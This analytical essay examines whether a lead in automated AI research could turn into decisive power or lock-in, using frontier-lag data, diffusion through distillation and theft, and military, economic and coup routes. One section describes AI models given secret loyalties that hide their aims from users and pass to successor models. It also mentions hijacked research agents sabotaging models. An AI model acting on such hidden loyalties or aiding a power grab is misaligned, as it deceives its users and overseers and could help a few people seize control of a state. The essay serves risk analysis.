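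The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress might still leave one project far enough ahead to dominate. He withdrew the main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which compares the leader and follower to two cars. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both, its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

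His comparison fits the four-month example. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and then the leader's pace triples. If 90% of the increase comes from tools and ideas that everyone shares, the follower's pace rises to 2.8 times what it was. A year later, the capability ratio has risen from 2.2 to 3.4, while the lag has fallen from four months to a little over two. If instead each company speeds up only when its own systems reach a certain level, the lag stays at four months and the ratio rises to 10.

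Kokotajlo and those who expect the lead to compound therefore disagree about how much of the leader's acceleration its rivals share, which is measurable in principle. At the start of 2026, the signs suggested that they shared much of it. Ball described all the major American companies as automating their research at once, and expected each to bring enormous new data centres into use within a year. Rivals would share less of the acceleration if companies kept their best models internal.

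### What the record at the frontier shows

Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, seventeen more models led for a median of about seven weeks each, and none lasted a hundred days. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the steps from one leader to the next became more frequent but smaller.

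Many of those changes were between two models from the same company. OpenAI had the top model on Epoch AI's scores from 10 June 2025 until the count ended a year later, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. The lead among companies, which is what matters for lock-in, was therefore much more stable than the median of seven weeks suggests.

The lead was also small. Anthropic passed the score of OpenAI's best December model after eight weeks and the score of OpenAI's best March model after twelve. It came within 0.3 points of the April model in seven weeks. If capability grows tenfold a year, a lag of seven to twelve weeks means the leading model is about 1.4 to 1.7 times as capable. Even the order at the top was uncertain. ProPakistani reported in June that Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but Epoch AI's table for the count has GPT-5.5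 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Each model's uncertainty range spans more than ten points.

Other followers are further back. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The increase is small and could easily be chance over so short a period.

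The arrival of reasoning models is the closest thing to a test of whether a lead compounds. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and its successor o1 kept it until late March 2025, so the new method put the company ahead for a little over six months. Progress across the field sped up, and rivals soon had reasoning models of their own. No later model has led for as long as o1 did. This is what Christiano and Kokotajlo would expect, and it counts against the view that faster progress by itself lengthens a lead.

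But a method that others can learn is very different from a private workforce of automated researchers. People still did most of the research during the period that Epoch AI studied, and competitors could buy access to each other's best released models. Epoch AI's count also ends before the newest models in METR's assessment. The count is good evidence that leads have been short under those conditions, but we can infer little from it about full automation, when a company might for the first time have a large speed advantage that it didn't have to sell.

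Epoch AI dates each model from its release, so a lead that grew through internal use would not appear in the index until the leader released the system. Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Outsiders might then see frequent changes at the top of the public ranking while the lag between the companies' internal systems grew.

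## How rivals catch up: publication, copying, theft and independent discovery

A follower in AI rarely has to repeat all of the leader's work. It can read papers, hire the leader's staff, download open-weight models, train on the leader's outputs, pay to use the leader's system, steal it, or find the same methods independently. Diffusion is the spread of methods, models and skills through these channels. Whether rivals catch up in time will depend largely on how well the channels work after AI takes over research.

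### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can download and test them. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 depends on a lenient rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

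The stricter figure fits the other data better. The average gap was 8 points on the Capabilities Index. The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, so it took about seven months to gain 8 points. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

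Even six months may underestimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The comparison also leaves out any models that closed developers have not released.

Hacking ability is worth testing separately because it matters for both theft and power. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which examined GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it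 has only a few. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

AISI found longer lags in 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also described a narrowing gap that December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later measurements, one of cyber ability and one of visual reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

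| Date of report | Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AISI | General ability, from other groups' data | 4–8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 (6–10 in most of 2025) |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 |

The tests differ too much to show a trend within 2026, but the later figures show no sign that the lag kept shrinking. Over a longer period, the lag has clearly fallen. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek-R1, a capable open-weight reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

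The price of an existing AI ability also falls quickly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. On tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect what the computation costs. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A leader whose power depended on being the only one with a certain ability would therefore have to use that ability soon.

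### How methods spread

A published paper gives followers a method, usually without every detail that makes it work, but they can often fill in the rest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Publication also helps leaders, because the biggest AI companies still follow the academic literature. A follower that publishes a good idea gives it to rivals with more chips.

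Automated research gives a leader more reason to keep its methods secret, because a method that speeds up research would help a rival with everything it does next, while a new method for building chatbots would help it sell chatbots. A company may respond by withholding information, as Anthropic did when it cut parts of METR's November assessment. METR had submitted about 100 pages. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Mowshowitz noted in thezvi that the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

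In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish gave two reasons for not publishing details of what was driving the speed-up. The details were "commercially sensitive", and publishing them might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which he argued would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. So Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy part of its advantage from a written description, which would be of little use to them if its speed came only from chips. It is unclear how large that part is, because a company about to sell shares to the public has other reasons to keep valuable information private.

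Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI, for example, but many others move from universities and small companies to large ones. Epoch AI thinks pay favours the leading companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

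Full automation would make it harder for rivals to catch up by hiring a company's researchers. If AI systems had the ideas and ran the experiments, fewer people would know enough to be worth hiring, and the company could limit what each of them saw. In 2026, however, people still supplied most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's models. While that lasts, a researcher who directs hundreds of AI agents may know more about the company's work than any researcher did before, and could take more of that knowledge to a competitor.

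Followers can also work out a method independently. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once somebody has done it, others know it is possible and put in the effort. A leader that sells its best model unavoidably shows rivals what is possible. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some had begun building such models only after DeepSeek's success. They could study those open models, so copying also contributed to their progress.

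AI could make this kind of reconstruction much faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could find hidden weaknesses in the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Finding out how a rival trained its model is harder, because a chatbot's answers reveal much less than a software fix does, and every guess needs an experiment. Still, a follower with thousands of automated researchers could test far more guesses than one with a few hundred people.

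Those experiments need chips. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that follow the frontier closely, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. Training also takes time. A follower that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, and during a burst the leader could get far ahead in that time. If the leader never released the model, the follower might not know there was anything to copy.

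### Copying and renting finished models

The developer of an open-weight model gives away the product of its training run. Anyone with enough chips can run the model, alter it and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. An open-weight model that could do AI research would give every developer with enough chips a research workforce.

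This channel depends on the decisions of a few companies, and those decisions change. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. A leader in automated research would have little reason to publish its best model. A follower might still publish its own, for instance to take customers from the leader, but that would only bring others up to the follower's level.

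Rivals can get around a closed developer's refusal to publish through distillation, which means sending the closed model many questions and training their own model on the answers. DeepSeek showed how much ability can pass to a smaller model when it trained several versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on outputs from R1. On a test of difficult mathematics, R1 scored 97.3% and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8%. On a test of expert-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the same Qwen model scored 49.1%, and a version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%. Mathematical skill evidently transferred better than scientific knowledge.

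The best-documented dispute began when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and according to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic competes with the three companies, and even if its accusation is entirely accurate, outsiders can't tell how much the data improved their models.

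Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Effective compute has recently grown about 13.5-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of nearly 11 months. If distillation reduced the disadvantage to threefold, the lag would be about five months, which is close to what researchers have measured. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation ignores all the other ways followers catch up, and total spending is a poor guide to how much compute goes into any one model.

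Distillation has other limits. Distilled models often do well on a few benchmarks and worse elsewhere. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably also has to let its model learn by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. Above all, a rival can only distil a model it can use, so a leader can prevent distillation of its best system by keeping it internal.

The same decision would stop rivals from paying to use the leader's model for their own research, the route that Whitfill described. Even if the leader sells access, it sets the price, decides which uses to allow and can end the service. A follower that lost access could run the best open-weight model on its own chips, but that model would be about half a year behind the frontier. That lag would be far more serious during a burst than at the ordinary pace of progress.

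### Theft

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without training it. Theft is therefore the way a follower could get a model that the leader has never released. But the thief gets only one generation of the technology, and still needs chips to run it and knowledge to improve it. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American company's model but remains behind because it has less compute.

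Nobody can estimate from public information how much theft helps rivals catch up, because thieves have good reason to keep quiet and a company that discovers a theft may not want to announce it.

Automation makes a model's weights more valuable to steal, because a model that can do research can do the work of an entire research staff for anyone with enough chips. It also gives attackers new ways in. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that AI research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of such an agent might also sabotage the models it was helping to build. On the other hand, a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people whom a foreign government could bribe or threaten, and it can use its best AI to look for weaknesses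 in its own defences. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. But if leading companies stopped publishing and selling their best models, rivals would have a much stronger motive to steal them.

### First movers in business

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management researchers Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced the advantages of being first to superior technology, scarce resources that the first company can claim, and customers' reluctance to switch. Followers can save money by copying, wait until it is clear which products work, and adopt a new technology while the leader sticks with the old one. In AI, a leader can buy up chips and learn from private records of its experiments, while a follower can distil the leader's models and avoid its failed ideas.

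In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from sources written at the time. Almost half the pioneers had failed. The companies that led the market in its early period of growth did much better in the long run, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Many earlier studies had found large advantages for pioneers, but they relied on surveys of companies that were still in business. These surveys left out pioneers that had failed and counted some successful latecomers as pioneers.

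These results are a good reason to doubt that the first company to automate its research would necessarily stay ahead. But the analogy is weak. Video recorders could not help their first manufacturer design better ones, whereas AI systems could help design their successors. The manufacturer's followers also had years to respond, while a burst of AI progress might be over within a year. And a company that dominates a market still has to obey the law, but the lock-in argument concerns an actor that might become strong enough to stop its rivals by force. The record of ordinary business is most relevant while people direct the research and companies earn their money by selling their best models, and less relevant to a leader that no longer needs customers.

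### A simple model of catching up

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that a follower advances faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. A simplified version of their idea, with invented numbers, illustrates how the channels interact with automated research.

Let D be the gap between leader and follower in orders of magnitude of effective compute, so that D = 1 means a tenfold lead. Each year the leader's research adds g orders of magnitude and the follower's own research adds h. Copying closes the gap at a rate c, which stands for all the channels together. Then

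change in D per year = (g − h) − cD

The gap stops changing at D = (g − h)/c, where copying exactly offsets the leader's faster research. The capability ratio is then 10^D, and both sides advance at the leader's pace, so the rival lags by D/g years.

| Case | g | h | c | Capability ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 months |
| Only the leader automates | 6 | 1 | 3 | 46 | 3.3 months |
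| Both automate | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 3 weeks |
| Both automate, and secrecy halves copying | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 6 weeks |

With these numbers, whether the follower also automates its research matters far more than whether the leader becomes more secretive. A leader that automates alone gradually gains a large advantage, even though its rivals copy as well as before. The ratio rises from 2.2 to about 15 four months after the leader speeds up, and to about 40 after a year.

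If copying stopped completely, c would be zero and the gap would keep growing. A leader that had automated alone would extend its lead by five orders of magnitude a year for as long as the difference in speed lasted. Any copying at all puts an upper limit on the gap in this model, but the limit can be enormous. If c fell to 0.5 in the second case, D would approach 10.

The model overstates followers' ability to catch up because it assumes they can copy everything. A follower can obtain methods and even weights, but if the leader has ten times as many chips, that part of the gap remains until the follower gets more. The model also assumes that copying speeds up in proportion to the gap, however wide it becomes. But a follower that is very far behind might be unable to understand or run what it copied.

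The measured lags don't determine c either. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year (g = 1) and the follower stays four months behind. The follower might do no useful research of its own and copy very effectively (h = 0, c = 3), or it might do most of the work itself and copy only a little (h = 0.8, c = 0.6). The lag would be the same in both cases for years. If the leader then closed every channel, the capability ratio would grow tenfold a year in the first case and about 60% a year in the second.

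## How a research lead could become power over others

A company with the best AI in the world still has to obey the law, buy electricity and work in buildings that the police can enter. To gain power over others, the company or its government would have to use the AI to do something that others could neither prevent nor counter. It might gain military or cyber superiority, grow until it was much larger than the rest of the world's economy, or take control of a state from within. These routes require leads of very different sizes, and some ways of taking over a state require no lead over rival developers at all.

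### Military and cyber superiority

The most direct way to gain a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is to invent weapons that nobody else can match. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how much labour a leader could put into this. If AI systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion of them by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000. The systems would work around the clock, so they could do as much work as 5 million to 50 billion people. That is between a quarter and 2,500 times the current worldwide research and development workforce, which is equivalent to about 20 million full-time workers.

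But engineers also have to build and test weapons, and armies need them in large numbers. Paul Scharre, who studies military uses of AI, expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that logistics slow physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. Whoever leads in AI research might therefore be able to use an advantage in hacking within weeks. But the victim of a cyberattack keeps its army and territory and can repair much of the damage.

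A leader would also have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes dominance below the nuclear level from a strategic monopoly, which would also free a state from the nuclear threat. The monopoly is much harder to achieve. Suppose a rival can launch 300 warheads, and the leader can stop each one with 99% reliability, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is only about 5%. At 99.9% reliability it is about 74%, which still leaves a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city.

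There is no accepted way to convert a capability ratio into odds like these. During a burst, a four-month lead could bring a tenfold advantage in effective compute. That might matter a great deal in hacking, but it seems far too little to make 300 warheads harmless. A ratio in the thousands might be enough to design the necessary defences. Building and installing them would probably take years unless software alone was enough, and the leader would have to finish before its rivals caught up or attacked.

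### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how a country might become dominant without attacking anyone. When all countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it would stay that way. Davidson thinks AI could end this pattern once it can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. (Most economists, he acknowledges, do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.) In his simplest version,

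Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k determines how strongly the size of an economy raises its growth rate. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and k is set so that the larger initially grows by 3.3% a year and the smaller by 2.2%. The larger bloc's share of world output rises to 67% after 15 years, 86% after 27, and 98% less than three years after that. The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output after 30 years, so it must stop being accurate before then, but it shows how a modest difference in size could become an enormous one.

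One of Davidson's several conditions is that the leader starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25%. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson suggests that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The eightfold rise has to apply to American output relative to everyone else's, since eight times 25% exceeds 100%.) But Britain's rise took generations, and the American one would have to happen before others adopted the same technology. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could meet this condition at once.

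The leader also has to do without some foreign goods, or credibly threaten to. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its former level. Davidson thinks a leader might accept a temporary loss to gain lasting dominance, or cut its ties gradually.

Davidson is most doubtful about the last condition, that the leader must stop others from copying its technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' labour abroad, for example by having AI teach German workers to build robots in German factories. The next generation of robots would then also start out in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by companies that compete fiercely with one another. Davidson concludes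 that the leading country probably could outgrow the others if it tried hard to stop the spread of technology, but he doesn't know whether it would. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, with export controls on chips as an early step.

This route takes a long time. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and doubles it every year, while everyone else doubles theirs every two years, the leader needs about 12 years to reach 99%. A lead of a few months in AI research would therefore have to become a lasting difference in growth. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is more optimistic about the leader's chances, and thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a sufficient head start in an intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe"), provided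 that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The commenter expects full automation to stop most leaks, but it would not stop anyone from buying a robot and taking it apart.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could come to own more capital than the rest of the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the monopoly lasted nine more months, the company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson at first expected a doubling to take about a year, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later judged the scenario more plausible, because the company would be using the much better AI systems that exist after a software explosion. Even so, factories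 would have to multiply at an unprecedented speed without the government intervening.

### Taking over a state from within

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power, because AI systems could do all these jobs and their loyalty would depend on how someone trained them.

A head of state could openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. If its developers trained it to follow both the law and the president but never settled which comes first, the AI might carry out an illegal order to disperse the legislature. Davidson and colleagues call this singular loyalty. It could arise without anyone planning a coup, for instance when an army rushes robots into service during a crisis.

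A secret loyalty is harder to notice. The head of an AI company could have AI researchers train the next model to serve him while appearing to serve its users. That model would help build its successors, and each generation would pass the loyalty on. Years later, the armed forces might buy drones whose software came from this line of models. Automated research makes this much more feasible, because today a company's staff would have to do the work, and many of them could report it. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe such deception as basic and easy to discover.

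A few people might also have sole access to the best AI. They could use it to plan a campaign, find loopholes in the constitution, hack the army's robots, or design weapons and have automated factories build them in secret. They might not need to control much of the army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win when the rest of the army stays out of the fight, and hackers might be able to keep it out.

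The lead these methods need varies widely. A president whose soldiers are obedient robots needs no lead over other AI developers, only an advantage over his own country's courts, legislature and citizens. A company head with a secret plan needs better AI than the auditors who inspect his models, from the first training run until the coup. Hacking an army or secretly building one probably takes the largest lead, because the opponent is a state that can defend itself with the second-best AI. During a burst of AI progress, a lead of a few months could be enough.

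The coup might take only a day, but preparing for it could take many years. Most of these methods work only if armies and governments have already handed much of their work to AI, and the systems would have to be far more capable than those of 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote. A successful coup would also give the new rulers control of only one country. If that country led in AI, they could then try the military or economic route with nobody at home to stop them.

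### How quickly power follows from better AI

All these routes require people to use AI outside the laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that transformative effects will take decades, because developing methods, turning them into applications and getting people to adopt those applications happen at different speeds. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs. They expect similar delays even if AI improves itself, because building a better model does not reform institutions or change laws.

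Being first to develop a technology may bring little power. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Others could buy and copy that technology over decades, though. The comparison would fit less well if a technology's owner kept the best version and used it against others.

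*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to past technologies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect military rivalry to push armies into adopting AI before they have made it safe.

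Much of this dispute concerns how fast society as a whole will change, but an actor that wants power needs only a few organisations to change. A hospital's reluctance to use AI, for example, would not prevent a cyberattack. Slow adoption is therefore a weak objection to the cyber route, but a very strong one to the economic route, which depends on transforming factories, mines and transport. Slow adoption would also delay coups that rely on robot soldiers. According to Scharre, AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence department's budget, and the real contest between the United States and China is over whose armed forces can use the technology well, which the country with the best models could lose.

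Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think many limits on AI's power should lie outside the technology, where people can maintain them. On this reading, slow adoption is partly a choice, and a government afraid of falling behind could choose to adopt AI faster.

### A leading company and its government

A company that pulled far ahead would still operate inside a state with police, courts and an army. The state could regulate it, requisition its computers or take it over. The US government has seized control of private industries quickly before. In December 1917, Woodrow Wilson put most of the country's railways under government control two days after announcing it. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. Both seizures would have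 fit well within a four-month lead. But Wilson and Truman knew exactly what they wanted to control, while a government might not know what an AI company's internal models could do.

Ordinary legal tools are slower. Davidson and colleagues note that complex antitrust cases often last many years, that new laws can take years too, and that American law allows monopolies that have not behaved anti-competitively. A company could use this time to lobby, hide its economic power in subsidiaries and make the government dependent on its services. But a determined government could still cut off its electricity and chips or detain its managers. A company acting alone against its government therefore seems the least likely winner, unless it can hide what it is doing until it no longer needs permission.

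Nationalisation would remove that danger but create another. A government that merged all frontier projects into one would have both the best AI and an army, and Davidson and colleagues think it could gain a lead of many years. Its head of state would be well placed to stage a coup from above. They also warn that whoever ran the project could secretly make its AI systems loyal to himself.

A company and its state could also work together without a merger. The state can supply what the company lacks, including land, power stations, soldiers and laws that restrict its competitors, and the company can supply the AI. Such a partnership is more dangerous to other countries than a company alone. The company is also harder for the state to control than an ordinary supplier, because officials who depend on a single developer may have nobody else able to check its models. It is unclear whether the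 president, the company's head or both would hold any power the partnership gained abroad, and the consequences for the country's own citizens would be very different in each case.

### Threats and sabotage by rival states

A leading state has no government above it, so other states are the main check on its power. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before that state became too strong. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strike data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They therefore oppose a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because it would alarm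 rivals and give them an obvious target.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) begins its reply to critics with the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That motive is plausible, but a superpower would also have to threaten sabotage in time. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its computers are serving customers or running automated researchers. A software explosion needs no new buildings, so visible signs might appear only after the leader had gained a large advantage.

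Sabotage also carries risks for the attacker, which would have to decide, on uncertain evidence, that the danger of being dominated outweighed the danger of war with a nuclear power. The leader could repair its data centres, move its work elsewhere or strike back with better cyber weapons. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leading project might sabotage its rivals' training runs first. Still, even an imperfect threat of sabotage weakens the argument that a research lead would result in lock-in. A leader that loses three months of a four-month lead to damaged equipment has little time left, and the fear of attack may persuade it to share its gains or accept limits.

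### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb, and the United States did not use its monopoly to force the Soviet Union to stop any of this.

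The United States had very few atomic weapons for much of its monopoly: 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. Crews needed days to assemble one, and few aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. An AI leader might similarly design a new weapon in weeks but still have only a handful when its rivals caught up.

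American leaders were also reluctant. Truman regarded the bomb as a weapon of last resort and kept it in civilian hands, and in 1946 his government proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. After six years of world war, few people wanted another, though the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. Reluctance could restrain an AI leader too, depending on who is in charge. A ruler who had just taken power in a coup would be less likely to hesitate, and it is easier to order an attack that disables a rival's computers than one that kills the people of a city.

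Espionage shortened the American lead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as a thief with stolen model weights would still need chips. The United States also overestimated its lead. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

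The analogy is weaker in other respects. AI could help its developer design better AI, catch spies and build factories, and so lengthen the lead that produced it, whereas atomic bombs helped with none of these. Each new bomb also needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, while a developer can copy software onto any suitable chip it owns. Even after winning a war with atomic bombs, the United States would have needed millions of soldiers and officials to occupy the Soviet Union, at a time when it was sending such people home. With enough capable machines, a victor could police a defeated country with far fewer people.

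Another difference favours the followers. In 1945 nobody could answer an American nuclear attack in kind, but a state that led in AI today would face rivals that have had nuclear weapons for decades. It would have to overcome them during a lead that, on the evidence so far, might last only months, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

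## What would become permanent: the actor, its values or its institutions

An actor that gains a decisive strategic advantage could still lose it. The American nuclear monopoly ended when a rival built its own bomb. Rulers have fallen because they died, because their soldiers changed sides, or because their subjects came to believe something new. Lock-in requires all these causes of change to stop working. How AI might stop them depends on whether what lasts is a ruling group, the values of its AI systems or a set of institutions.

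### A ruling group that no longer needs other people

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe four common reasons governments have fallen and explain how advanced AI could remove each one. The last column of the table adds what could still bring change.

| Cause of change | Example | How AI could remove it | What could still bring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | One power dominates the world | Rivals it has not disarmed |
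| Ageing and succession | New leaders in communist states | Medicine ends ageing, or AI systems rule | The ruler's own change of mind |
| Technology that favours new values | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | The ruling group is too strong for any invention to help its opponents | Inventions made before the group is that strong |
| Rebellion | Military coups | AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials | Flaws in the systems' loyalty |

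The evidence on ageing is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, but the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both can be right, because most dictators lose power before old age removes them, while a party that rules for decades will change leaders several times. An army that never rebels would therefore do much more than immortality to keep a particular ruler in power.

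Strikes would not threaten a government whose AI systems also ran the farms, power stations and factories. Its opponents could harm it only by taking action, such as building weapons, and it could watch for that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the extreme case in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average output per person. If prices fell a hundredfold, it would cost under $900. Most regimes would need far less surveillance, since they would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for other planets.

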